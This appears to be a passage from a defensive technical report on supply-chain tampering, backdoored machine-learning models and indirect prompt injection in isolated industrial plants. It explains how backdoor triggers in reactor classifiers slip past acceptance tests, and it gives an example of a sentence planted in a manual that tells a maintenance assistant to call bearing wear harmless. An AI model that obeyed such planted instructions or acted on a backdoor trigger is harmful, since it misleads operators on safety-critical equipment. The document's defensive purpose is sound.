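That would be too slow to catch Stuxnet's 15-minute burst of speed. A stronger signal gives a faster answer, but it also disturbs the process more and wears the pump. The random choices must also stay secret. An attacker on the link to the remote unit can read each command, work out the 6 millimetres and add them to the replayed reading. An attacker who controls only the supervisory link has a harder task, as long as the PLC does not report its random choices over that link.

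Neither method detects a sensor that measures the water level correctly but reports it half a metre too low. Authentication succeeds because the reading did come from that sensor and nobody altered it on the way. The readings also rise and fall with the test signal as expected, because the offset doesn't affect the changes. A test signal could reveal only a cruder manipulation, in which the sensor repeats a constant or a recording.

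## Tampered installers and engineering software

Message authentication and random test signals both run on software installed from a disc or a drive. If an attacker has altered that software, the plant can't rely on either check. In three known incidents, attackers altered software once in the post, once on a download site, and once on engineers' computers after installation. None of these attacks targeted machine learning, but the third matters to any plant that trains or tests a model on simulated data.

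### Discs altered in the post

Some scientists who attended a 2009 conference in Houston later received a CD in the post with pictures from the event. The CD also contained malware, according to *Equation Group* (2015) by the Russian security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky attributes the malware to a highly skilled group that it calls the Equation Group. It thinks the attackers intercepted the discs in transit and replaced them with altered copies, a technique known as interdiction.

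The interception is an inference, because Kaspersky doesn't know exactly how the attackers got at the discs. It doesn't believe the organisers altered them on purpose. Goodin (2015), in *How “Omnipotent” Hackers Tied to NSA Hid for 14 Years*, writes only that the CD "seems" to have been tampered with in the mail. Someone at the company that copied the discs could also have tampered with them.

*Equation Group*, a technical analysis on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, reports that when a recipient inserted the disc, Windows's autorun feature started a program that tried three ways of gaining administrator rights. Two of these used flaws that were not yet publicly known. The program showed the pictures and then installed a small implant, which sent basic details of the computer to the attackers. They could then send more capable malware to computers that interested them. If the implant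 couldn't reach its server for 180 days, it removed itself. On an isolated computer it would have achieved little, and staff who looked for it a year later might have found nothing.

Kaspersky also found malware on an installation CD for Oracle's database software, alongside the genuine installer. That disc is closer to what a plant receives, because plants have to install software for their historians.

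The link between the discs and the Equation Group is fairly strong, since Kaspersky knows of nobody else who used this malware. The group's identity is less certain. Kaspersky named no agency, but noted that the group had used two exploits before they appeared in Stuxnet, and concluded that the Equation Group and Stuxnet developers were the same or worked closely together. Schneier on Security's *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools* (2015) calls the group "almost certainly the NSA", the US National Security Agency, and cites a former NSA employee who spoke to Reuters.

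### A pirated copy of Windows

In the second case, the victims downloaded the altered software themselves, so the attackers did not need to intercept anything. Mandiant's *Trojanized Windows 10 Operating System Installers Targeted Ukrainian Government* (2022) describes a Windows 10 installation disc image posted on a Ukrainian file-sharing site and a Russian one. The image installed a working Ukrainian-language copy of Windows, but the attackers had added a command to two of its scheduled tasks so that the computer also contacted their server and ran whatever it sent back. A setup script turned off automatic updates and Windows' reports to Microsoft.

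Infected computers at three Ukrainian organisations began contacting the server in mid-July 2022. A Mandiant analyst told SC Media that all three were government bodies. The attackers collected details of each computer and installed further tools only on those they found interesting. On at least one, they stole files from a removable drive plugged into it. Attackers could steal a plant's historian data in the same way if someone exports it to a removable drive and plugs the drive into an infected office computer.

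Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, did not have enough information to name a sponsor. It noted that groups linked to Russian military intelligence had attacked some of the same organisations with data-destroying malware at the start of the war. This suggests that the two sets of attackers had similar interests, but not that they were the same people.

The added command would have failed on an air-gapped network because it could not have reached a server. The method could still work there if an attacker put everything needed for the sabotage into the image, as Stuxnet's makers did with their malware. Engineers also have good reasons to turn off automatic updates on isolated computers, so an image with updates already disabled might look convenient.

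### Fast16 and the altered calculations

In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of fast16, malware whose main parts date from 2005. According to *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026), fast16 spread across a site's network and installed a driver, a low-level component of Windows, on each computer. When someone opened a targeted engineering program, the driver changed some of the program's instructions as they loaded from disk into memory. The engineering program then appeared to work normally but gave some wrong results.

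Fast16 did its damage after the supplier had delivered a sound program, and it left the program's file on the disk unchanged. How the malware reached the first computer on the site is unknown.

An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer. SentinelOne notes that this would have exposed the sabotage, which is probably why the malware copied itself to other computers on the same network. With every computer infected, the second calculation would have given the same wrong answer as the first. The malware got into the other computers through weak or default administrator passwords.

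SentinelOne could not establish which programs fast16 targeted but named three candidates. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis from the same month, also lacked solid evidence of the target, but found that the code monitored a running simulation and changed values only after the simulation reached a certain stage. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes, materials and explosions. Symantec concluded that the malware altered only full-scale simulations of explosions, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. A user who checked the software on a small test problem would have seen correct results.

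The malware could alter up to ten versions of the software. Its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one, and Symantec suggests that users had noticed something odd and gone back to the older version. Symantec also thinks an expert could have spotted inconsistencies, because the malware changed single outputs without adjusting others that depended on them. The journalist Kim Zetter writes in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the likely aim was to delay engineers by making them believe that sound designs were failing.

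The main clue to who made fast16 is a list of drivers from an NSA tool, which an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The list included instructions for NSA operators who found another country's malware on a computer, and the instruction for fast16 was to carry on. This fits an American or allied origin but doesn't prove it. The target is also inferred. Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain it was Iran, but David Albright, the physicist it quotes, does not exclude North Korea or Syria. *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, from the Chinese security company Antiy, disputes SentinelOne's account. The attribution is therefore less certain than the analysis of the code, on which SentinelOne and Symantec largely agree.

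### When the simulator is wrong

DCOD's *Fast16* (2026), a French-language article, calls corrupted training data for AI a direct continuation of fast16's strategy. The comparison is reasonable, although fast16 did not involve machine learning. Plants have few records of dangerous conditions and don't create them deliberately to collect training data, so engineers often simulate them. They may then use the same simulator for the acceptance test that a model has to pass before the plant uses it.

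Let f be the true behaviour of the process and b the error that the tampering adds. The simulator's output is s = f + b. A well-trained model m learns to reproduce s, so

in the acceptance test, m − s ≈ 0, but in the plant, m − f ≈ b.

More simulated training data brings m closer to s but does not reduce b. The model passes because the test compares it with the simulator it learnt from.

Suppose that a valve fault at the invented water works raises the inflow to 60 litres a second while 15 flow out. The surplus of 2,700 litres a minute raises the level in the 10-square-metre tank by 27 centimetres a minute. Malware has altered the simulator to show only two-thirds of the true rise whenever the inflow exceeds 40 litres a second, so it shows 18 centimetres a minute. If the tank has 90 centimetres of room left, a model trained on this simulator will give the operators an estimate of five minutes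 to shut off the water by hand. The tank will actually overflow after three minutes and 20 seconds.

A comparison with the historian would not reveal the problem either, because the simulator is still correct at the normal inflow of 20 litres a second. Once the plant entered the conditions for which the simulator had been altered, an anomaly detector trained on that simulator would predict a rise of 18 centimetres when the measured rise was 27. The residual of 9 centimetres exceeds the 5-centimetre threshold, so the detector would raise an alarm. If this happened every day, staff would soon discover that the simulator was wrong, though they might blame the detector first, but if it happened only once in ten years, they would not find out until the emergency was under way.

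An accidental bug in the simulator would have the same effect, but tampering is worse because the attacker can confine the error to conditions the plant's engineers rarely check.

The easiest defence is to check the simulator's outputs against each other. A surplus of 2,700 litres spread over 10 square metres must raise the level by 27 centimetres, so a simulated rise of 18 centimetres is impossible. But an attacker who also changed the simulated outflow to 30 litres a second would pass this check, because the surplus would then match the smaller rise.

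Engineers can also run the same cases on a second computer that has never been on the first one's network. This would expose malware like fast16, which alters the simulator after installation. It would not expose a tampered installer if both copies came from the same disc. To detect that, engineers need to compare the results with those from another supplier's simulator or with measurements from a real process. Either comparison has to include full-scale runs of the extreme conditions the model is meant to handle, since a small test problem may not trigger the tampering.

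Some AI systems now start simulations themselves. *National Ignition Facility* (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes an assistant for designing fusion targets. A specially trained language model turns a designer's request into input files for a physics simulation and launches it on a supercomputer. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with the simulator. But the assistant depends on it just as a trained model does, and people may check results less closely when they did not set up the run themselves.

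### Carrying a file into the plant

Plants can catch some altered software before it reaches the control network. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) is a two-page guide to using USB sticks, discs and other removable media. WaterISAC's *New NIST Guide for OT Environments* (2025), a notice to water utilities, says such devices are dangerous but that utilities can't simply stop using them.

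Little measured evidence shows how often removable media bring malware into plants. ESET's review of malware that crossed air gaps doesn't show what share of drives are infected. Forescout's *NIST Compliance for SP 1334* describes a resurgence of Ramnit, malware that once stole banking details and now infects engineering workstations. Forescout sells security products for plant networks, so its account is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

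The table shows one delivery, such as a new version of the historian software, going through a typical procedure. NIST's guide doesn't include quarantine or two-person transfer, but a plant can add them.

| Step | What staff do | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drive | Use only labelled drives that the plant bought and keeps locked away | A disc or stick from outside | An altered file that staff copy to an approved drive |
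| Hash check | Compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the supplier's | Any change since the supplier calculated the hash | A change made before that |
| Scanning station | Scan the drive on a separate computer before and after use | Known malware | Malware that nobody has reported |
| Quarantine | Hold the file, scan it again later and install it on a spare computer | Malware that becomes known in the meantime, or that acts during the test | Malware that stays inactive on the test computer |
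| Two-person transfer | One person carries the file and another checks the hash and destination | A mistake or one dishonest employee | An altered file that both believe to be genuine |
| Log | Record who used which drive, where and when | Which computers received a file that later proves to be bad | Anything that nobody looks for |

The hash check would have exposed the altered Windows image if the reference hash came from Microsoft. The hash has to reach the plant by a different route from the file, because an attacker who replaces a disc can also replace the hash printed on its sleeve. Supplier signatures reduce this problem, and a plant can also use them on model files. Neither hash checks nor signatures would have helped against fast16, because it left the program file on the disk unchanged.

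NIST recommends scanning drives before and after use. The second scan can reveal malware that is already inside the plant and copies itself to drives. Old control computers often can't run current scanning software, so NIST advises scanning their drives on an approved alternative device. Because every drive passes through this device, an attacker who infected it could reach the whole plant, so it belongs in the trusted base.

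A log is more useful if it also records the hash of every file. When Mandiant published the hash of the Windows image in December 2022, an owner with such a log could have searched it for that hash and found every affected computer in minutes.

NIST also recommends reformatting a drive before using it on different equipment, but reformatting doesn't remove everything an attacker could hide. Kaspersky found Equation Group malware that survived reformatting by rewriting the hard drive's firmware, though only a few victims had it. A plant worried about this can bring files in on write-once discs and destroy the discs afterwards.

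### Malware that no scanner knows

Malware scanners mostly compare files with patterns from known malware. This works well for common malware, which infects thousands of computers and soon reaches security companies, but an alteration built for one plant may never reach them. In 2017, someone uploaded fast16's main program to VirusTotal, a public service that runs files through many scanners. In April 2026, only one of those scanners flagged it, with limited confidence.

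Adding more scanners doesn't solve this problem. If three scanners each miss a tenth of common malware and their errors are independent, together they miss only a thousandth of it. But if the malware is new, all three are likely to miss it for the same reason.

Quarantining software before use helps only if someone discovers the malware in the meantime. The attackers altered the Windows image in May 2022, and Mandiant described it seven months later. The delay was about five years for the Houston disc and more than twenty for fast16. A month in quarantine would not have exposed any of them, and a much longer quarantine would leave the plant without security updates.

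A trial installation on a spare computer is more likely to reveal tampering, but attackers can prepare for it. The program on the Houston disc did not install its implant if it found certain security products or if the date was later than 1 July 2010. Fast16 did not install itself on computers with any of 18 security products. A test computer with one of these products would have shown nothing unusual, so staff should also test on a computer without security software. The Windows image would have been easier to catch because it repeatedly tried to contact an outside server, which a test network can record.

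NIST also recommends allowlisting, which permits only approved programs to run instead of scanning for malicious ones. It can therefore block malware that nobody has seen before. It would probably have blocked fast16 if it had been in place before the infection. It would not have helped much against the altered Windows image, because the attackers used Windows's own tools and staff would have built the list of approved programs from an already compromised system.

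For computers that run simulations, Symantec recommends listing the installed drivers regularly and investigating any that are unsigned or unfamiliar. Fast16's driver might have stood out on such a list. But malware at that level of Windows can hide from the list, so it is safer to read the disk from a separate, clean computer and compare it with a record from the day of installation. Working out what an unfamiliar driver does can then take a long time. SentinelOne's researcher found the fast16 sample in 2019, and according to Zero Day he failed for years to decipher it before he and a colleague turned to AI for help.

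## Tampered model files and how to check them offline

A machine learning model can reach an isolated plant on the same disc as other software, and staff can check both for tampering in much the same way. These checks only compare the file with the one its supplier released, so they can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the supplier's version. Engineers can't find a backdoor by reading the file either, because a trained model is mostly a long list of numbers that mean nothing individually.

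### What arrives with a model

A supplier usually delivers several components, and an attacker can do harm by changing any of them. The table gives examples for a detector at the fictional water works.

| Component | Purpose | Example of a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | A backdoor makes the model ignore a fault when the trigger is present |
| Preprocessing code | Converts readings into the form the model expects | The code reduces every high level by a tenth |
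| Settings | List the inputs, their order and their units | Two sensors change places |
| Thresholds | Determine which residuals raise an alarm | 5 centimetres becomes 50 |
| Runtime libraries | Carry out the model's calculations | Malicious code runs with every prediction |

The threshold is probably the easiest target, since it is a single number that staff sometimes have good reason to edit. A plant that checks only the weights would not notice a tampered threshold.

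The plant therefore needs an inventory of every component, with its version, hash, source and date of approval. For the weights, the inventory should also list the training data, the company that trained them and any existing model the training started from. Like the log of carried files, the inventory lets staff find everything affected when a supplier reports a flaw. But it lists only what somebody declared, so it won't reveal a component that the supplier left out or didn't know about.

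### Files that run code when they load

Engineers write most machine learning programs in Python, whose built-in pickle format can store a trained model. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and these can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker who adds a malicious call can take control as soon as someone loads the file. On an engineering workstation, the attacker's code might then change the PLCs' programs, as Stuxnet did.

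Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, block most such calls by default, but an isolated plant may still have an older version. It is safer to ask the supplier for a format such as safetensors, which stores only the weights and a description of their layout. Staff could convert a pickle file themselves on a spare computer, but malicious code in the file could take over that computer and tamper with the converted copy.

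A model file that can't run code may still contain a backdoor in its weights. A safe format for the weights also doesn't protect the preprocessing code or the runtime libraries, which staff have to check as they would any other software.

### Six scenarios for nuclear reactors

Some designers of small nuclear reactors want them to run remotely or with little human control, which would give machine learning models more influence over safety than they have in most plants. Idaho National Laboratory has studied how attackers might exploit this. Its report *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out six scenarios. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes prototype attacks based on those scenarios.

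| Scenario | Prototype in the 2022 report |
|---|---|
| Poisoning a model that runs on a reprogrammable chip | None described |
| Planting a backdoor (a "trojan") in a classifier so that it reports events that excite nuclear engineers | Yes, on simulated reactor data |
| Gaining a lasting foothold in the computers that train models | None described |
| Fooling the face recognition at a secure door | Evasion of image and reactor models, but not of a door system |
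| Copying a model with an insider's help | Yes, with automated tools that built imitations of reactor models |
| Making a video surveillance model perform a different task | None described |

The researchers also built a prototype, outside the six, in which they flipped the labels on training data. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, a separate report from the same laboratory and Georgia Tech, also covers the last kind of attack in the table.

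Undergraduates did most of the technical work and wrote fictional stories about how criminals might use it. The lead investigator acknowledges that many of the attacks in these stories would probably fail in practice. In one, a hacker triggers a backdoor with a picture of a purple frog that staff share online, but the prototype takes reactor measurements as input and would never receive the picture. The prototypes are better evidence than the stories, but they are small. In the evasion test, changing the inputs by 1 per cent made a neural network mistake some simulated reactor faults for normal operation. Seven of 12 altered samples also misled a different type of model. But the original network was right only about 87 per cent of the time, so it was not hard to fool.

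### A backdoor in a reactor model

The backdoor prototype used data from the Asherah reactor simulator, with 97 measurements in each sample. The model classified the reactor as being in steady operation or in a transient, a disturbance such as a failed pump. The student who built the attack retrained a working model on 200 samples, half of which contained the trigger, a pattern of values in 12 of the 97 measurements.

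The retrained model still classified ordinary data with high accuracy, but usually gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary data did not change in the version that disguised transients as steady operation. The reverse version, which reported a transient during steady operation, could lead operators to shut down a healthy reactor. After the student corrected a mistake in the method, the attack worked in all 12 trials of one version and all six of the other.

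The attack also worked with 12 randomly chosen measurements, and five or six were generally enough. With fewer than five, accuracy on ordinary data tended to fall, which might have exposed the attack. Spirito and colleagues point out that needing more measurements also helps the defender, because several values are less likely than one to match the trigger by chance.

Hiding a backdoor in a real plant's model may be harder than these results suggest. The prototype had only two possible answers. When the student tried the method on two public sets of small pictures, each with ten possible answers, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell noticeably. A reactor model that distinguishes a dozen kinds of fault might also lose accuracy. The high success rate also may not carry over to readings that the retrained model has never seen, since the student suggested testing the trigger on outside data as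 a next step.

Still, the attack needed little equipment. The attacker needs the model or a similar one, some comparable data and an ordinary computer.

### Why acceptance tests miss backdoors

Before a plant uses a new model, engineers normally run it on test data and measure how often it is right. If the trigger occurs by chance in a fraction p of inputs and the engineers test n independent inputs, the probability that they never see the trigger is

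P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one input in a million, the probability that a test of 10,000 inputs misses it is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99 per cent. The engineers would need about 3 million inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

A trigger this rare is easy to make. If it requires each of six measurements to fall in a particular tenth of its range, and the measurements vary independently, it occurs once in a million inputs. Measurements in a real plant are linked, so the actual rate could be much higher or lower. Test inputs are rarely independent either. At one reading a second, 10,000 consecutive readings cover less than three hours, during which the plant may stay in a single operating state.

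Even a test that includes the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. A clean model that is 99 per cent accurate would make about 30,000 mistakes on 3 million inputs, and one more wrong answer would not stand out. Engineers would have to investigate each mistake or notice that some share a pattern.

At one reading a second, a one-in-a-million backdoor trigger would occur by chance about every 12 days, so the backdoor might activate too early and be discovered. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a combination of readings that the plant never produces, such as a full tank with no pressure at its base. Ordinary test data would not contain that trigger, but the attacker would have to falsify readings to set it off. A simple check that rejects physically impossible readings before they reach the model would block it.

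### Looking for a backdoor

Spirito and colleagues suggest several defences, including screening inputs for anomalies and retraining the model on clean data, but they did not test any of them against their prototype. They also suggest checking whether most of a model's mistakes are the same answer, which may indicate a backdoor. This is a poor test for a model with only two answers. One of their clean models misclassified nearly 9 per cent of steady samples as transients and never made the opposite mistake, so the test would have wrongly flagged it as backdoored.

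Other detection methods try to recover the trigger from the model's weights. A program searches for a small change to the inputs that makes the model give the same answer for almost every sample. An unusually small change may be the trigger, but this finding needs careful interpretation because small changes can also mislead clean models, as the evasion prototype shows. The search may also fail if the trigger is too complicated for the program to represent.

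For a plant, the most practical check may be a second model, trained by a different company on separate data. Staff run both models on the same readings and investigate when the outputs disagree. They don't need to know the backdoor's trigger, because a backdoor in one model is unlikely to exist in the other. The method can't prevent the first wrong answer, and staff will also spend time investigating disagreements that aren't caused by tampering. It also fails if both companies started from the same backdoored model, which is a good reason to record each model's origin in the inventory.

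Retraining a delivered model on the plant's own data may weaken a backdoor without removing it. Training a new model from scratch avoids any backdoor in the supplier's weights, but the data and training software still need to be sound. Many anomaly detectors are small enough to train this way, but a plant may have too few records of real faults to train a fault classifier.

Spirito and colleagues also recommend that plants keep a model's outputs for the lifetime of the facility. If an accident or later discovery raises doubts about the model, investigators can then check when it produced strange outputs and which readings came just before.

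### Hashes and signatures

Hashes and signatures can show whether somebody changed a file after its release. A typical check has five steps:

1. The supplier calculates each file's hash, also called its digest. With the common hash function SHA-256, the digest has 64 characters when written out.
2. The supplier lists the digests in a small file called a manifest, along with the model's name and version.
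3. The supplier uses its private key to calculate a signature for the manifest.
4. The plant uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature matches the manifest.
5. The plant calculates the digest of each file it received and compares it with the one in the manifest.

Changing a single weight will almost certainly produce a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same SHA-256 digest. The manifest also covers the settings and thresholds, so an attacker can't combine genuine weights with an altered threshold.

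As with installers, a digest on the same disc as the file doesn't protect against someone who can alter the disc, because they can replace both. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a similar weakness on model-sharing websites, where a provider may publish a file's checksum but users have no sure way to verify it. A signature solves this problem because the attacker doesn't have the supplier's private key. But if the plant also takes the public key from the disc, the attacker can replace that key and sign the altered manifest with a matching private key.

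A valid signature proves that someone with the supplier's private key signed this manifest, but not that the model is accurate or free of backdoors. In another of the Idaho stories, a software engineer takes a bribe and hides sabotage in what looks like a security patch for a PLC. If the company had signed the patch through its normal process, the signature would have been valid. Gan and Ghodsi cite a real case in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, interfered with the company's internal models. Signatures might have exposed those changes if the intern could not sign files, but not if the intern's work went through the normal signing process.

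### Checking the model each time it loads

If staff check a model only on delivery, an insider can replace it afterwards. In two of the Idaho stories, an insider swaps a plant's approved model for a backdoored one, in one case during scheduled maintenance. Sentry addresses this by checking the weights every time a computer loads them into the memory of its graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large models.

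Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and calculates the blocks' digests in parallel. In its main design, it then combines the digests in pairs until only one is left. Changing any block changes the final digest, so the signature check fails. Sentry can also calculate a digest for each layer, which could help engineers locate a change.

The check adds little delay. An ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Gan and Ghodsi report that their fastest design was between 11 and 269 times faster than an ordinary processor, depending on the model and the hash function. For GPT2-XL, the design needed 54 megabytes of memory on top of the model's 8,623. Signing a single digest took about 9 milliseconds. The system currently works only on NVIDIA's chips.

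Most plants don't need this speed for an anomaly detector. A detector with 100,000 weights of four bytes each takes up 400 kilobytes, which an ordinary processor could hash in about a millisecond at the GPT2-XL rate. A plant can therefore check a small model, its preprocessing code and its thresholds at every start without Sentry.

Sentry assumes that the model's provider and user are secure and that the key system is sound. It protects against tampering at any point between them, including on a model-sharing website or the user's own disk. If the provider signs a backdoored model, Sentry will accept it. It also checks the weights only after they reach the GPU, so a malicious pickle file could already have run its code. A plant should check the file's signature before opening it, even if it checks the weights again later.

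### How the first key arrives

Every signature check depends on the supplier's public key. The key isn't secret, but the plant has to be sure that it belongs to the supplier. The safest time to hand it over is before the first delivery, for example when engineers from both companies meet to sign the contract. Plant staff then store it on a device that nobody can overwrite.

If a meeting is impossible, the supplier can send the key on a disc and confirm the key's digest by telephone. An engineer at the plant should call a number from the contract, since an attacker could have printed a different one on the disc's packaging. Two people should compare all 64 characters. If they compare only the first eight, an attacker can generate keys until one matches, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, or about 12 hours at 100,000 attempts a second.

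A plant with many suppliers can simplify daily checks by creating its own signing key. Staff check the supplier's signature at a receiving station, test the model there and sign the approved files with the plant's key. Computers on the control network need only the plant's public key, and they refuse to load any file without the plant's signature. The private key should stay on a separate device that takes two people to use, so no single employee can approve a replacement model.

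### Expiry and revocation without a network

Public keys usually come with a certificate that names the owner and gives an expiry date. A model may stay in use long after that date. If the plant's software refuses to load a model because the certificate has expired, operators could lose a working detector after a restart, perhaps during an emergency. They may then be tempted to turn off signature checks.

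A trusted timestamp lets the plant accept a signed model after the supplier's certificate has expired. When the supplier signs the model, an independent timestamp service adds the date and its own signature. The plant can verify the timestamp offline if it already has the service's public key, and it then accepts the model if the certificate was valid on that date. A date that the supplier's computer writes into the file is no substitute, because someone who steals the signing key can write any date.

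Stolen keys are harder to deal with. Suppose a thief copies a supplier's key on 1 March, the supplier discovers the theft and revokes the key on 1 May, and the plant receives the new revocation list on 20 May. For the first 61 days, any computer would have accepted files the thief signed, with or without a network connection. The isolated plant would keep accepting them for another 19 days. Once the list arrives, plant staff should search the inventory for files signed with the stolen key. Models with a trusted timestamp from before 1 March can stay in use, and the others must be replaced or signed again with a new key.

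The plant should therefore require a recent revocation list with every delivery. The list has its own signature, so an attacker can't remove an entry, but an attacker who controls the disc can supply an older, validly signed list from before the theft. To prevent this, each list should have a number and an issue date, and staff can confirm the latest number by telephone before they accept the disc. The receiving station also needs an accurate clock to tell whether a list is out of date, so staff should check its time by hand.

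An attacker can also deliver an old model that the supplier signed but later withdrew because of a flaw. The station should refuse any version older than the one in the inventory unless two people approve the change. If a check fails on the control network, the computer should load the last approved version or run without the model, while the plant's ordinary alarms keep working.

Sigstore, the signing system that Sentry builds on, handles stolen or misused keys differently. According to Gan and Ghodsi, it records identities and signatures in a log that users consult during verification. An isolated plant can't consult the log directly. Staff could do so on a connected computer before the transfer, but the plant would then have to trust that computer's answer or bring in signed proof that it can check itself.

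The software that performs these checks belongs in the trusted base. In the Idaho story about the purple frog, the insider bypasses the plant's integrity checks, and Spirito and colleagues advise investigators to look for attempts to bypass them on the engineering workstation. Even a perfect signature system will not stop someone who can both replace the model and change the software that checks it, so a different person should maintain the checker.

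## A language-model maintenance assistant inside the plant

A plant can check the signature on a language model's file, but the model also takes in new text every time someone uses it. In an isolated plant, much of that text arrives on the same discs and drives as the software. Manuals, service bulletins and contractors' reports are therefore possible routes for an attack, even though they contain no programs.

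### How the assistant works

A large language model can run on an isolated computer if the plant buys enough graphics processors. Its training won't have covered the plant's own records, so developers usually add a search step called retrieval. Software divides manuals, procedures and old work orders into short passages and stores them in an index, the retrieval corpus. When an engineer asks why a pump is running hot, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question. It combines those passages and the question into a single text, the prompt, which the model uses to write its answer.

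Some assistants also use sensor data, which a separate program condenses into a short summary and adds to the prompt. The summary might report a rise in bearing temperature or an estimate of how long the pump will last. An assistant with more authority can propose maintenance by sending a structured request to another program, for example to create a work order. Developers call these requests tool calls, and an assistant that makes them is usually called an agent.

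### The document assistant at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear power plant, has an assistant that searches and summarises documents. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that the plant received eight NVIDIA H100 graphics processors to run the tool, Neutron Enterprise, from the start-up Atomic Canyon. Atomic Canyon and the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, said they were installing it without cloud access so that sensitive documents would stay on site. Utility Dive also reported that it would run locally. These reports don't establish that the system is air-gapped, because a computer without cloud access can still be on an office network.

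According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the plant's databases hold about 2 billion pages, and investigating a problem with one valve once took 181 working days. A PG&E vice president called the tool a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026) says the plant has used it regularly since August 2025. A consultant to the committee reported that people still make the decisions and check the tool's answers. He saw no significant safety concerns but recommended frequent reviews. None of these accounts describes the tool reading live sensors or issuing work orders.

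The Markup notes that a summary may be wrong but can't change the document it summarises. A worker who opens the original procedure will still see the correct text, provided the procedure is genuine.

Other products are meant to help diagnose faults. The vendor Nuclearn (2026) says its Equipment AI does this by combining historian data with work orders and procedures, and that several nuclear plants already use it, but the announcement doesn't name them. Axios reports in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting function for a separate, industry-wide assistant.

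### Instructions inside a document

Prompt injection means adding text to a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) calls it indirect when the text is in a document, email or record that software later adds to the prompt. An attacker can attempt this without a network connection to the plant. Suppose a supplier sends the invented water works a revised pump manual on a disc, and someone has added a sentence telling the assistant to describe bearing wear as harmless. Staff copy the manual into the retrieval corpus. Months later, an engineer asks about a noisy bearing, the software retrieves that passage, and the model may follow the added instruction.

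*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models are vulnerable because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but both measures only add the distinction afterwards. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". A plant can't count on the model ignoring malicious instructions, so it should limit what the assistant can do.

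The usual checks on incoming files offer little protection against misleading text. Malware scanners don't look for it, a signature can't expose it if the supplier's own employee wrote it, and many scanned records and contractors' reports have no signature. Staff can at least convert each new document to plain text at the receiving station and read what the model will receive, which may include text that isn't visible on the page. They could practically do this for ten new manuals, but not for millions of old pages.

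Injected text can also spread. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) points out that most industrial assistants read existing documents to write new ones. A false maintenance interval in a supplier's bulletin could reappear in one of the plant's own procedures, and removing the bulletin would not correct the procedure. The plant therefore needs a record of which documents a model helped to write and which sources it used.

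### A wrong recommendation that looks right

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve every action, and Diablo Canyon relies on it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a hypothetical scenario in which this safeguard fails and each step is plausible.

An electricity transmission company uses a supplier's assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant retrieves text from manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and suppliers' advisories. An attacker tampers with one of these sources or with a model update. During an incident, the assistant recommends an unsafe but believable diagnostic step or switching action. The operator, who is short of time, tired of alarms and missing some of the facts, accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure. The action puts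 more stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same false information, which delays recovery.

The operator checked the recommendation only against what a normal procedure looks like, and the attacker had made it look normal. Citations might not help. Atomic Canyon (2026) says its industry-wide assistant links its answers to source records, which makes ordinary errors easier to find. But if the source is false, an operator who follows the link will find text that confirms the bad advice. A citation would be more useful if it also showed when the document arrived and who approved it.

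This scenario helps explain why CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions. A plant that still wants an assistant to propose actions needs a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the assistant's text is.

### The two checks in ConfGuard

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) proposes such a check for predictive maintenance. It is a reference monitor, a small separate component that checks every proposed action. The attacker is assumed to be unable to alter it.

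In this system, a neural network estimates a machine's remaining life from its last 30 operating cycles of sensor readings. A language model combines the estimate with retrieved procedures and proposes a work order that calls for immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. The attacker wants either to suppress a necessary repair or to trigger an unnecessary one, and can add passages to the retrieval corpus, change the sensor readings by a limited amount, or do both.

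The first check runs before the language model and relies on the fact that machines don't repair themselves. Remaining life can't increase, and it can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle. The monitor takes the last 30 estimates it accepted, subtracts from each the number of cycles since then, and finds the median, A. For a machine that has begun to wear, the check is roughly

|f − A| > τ, where f is the new estimate and τ the permitted error.

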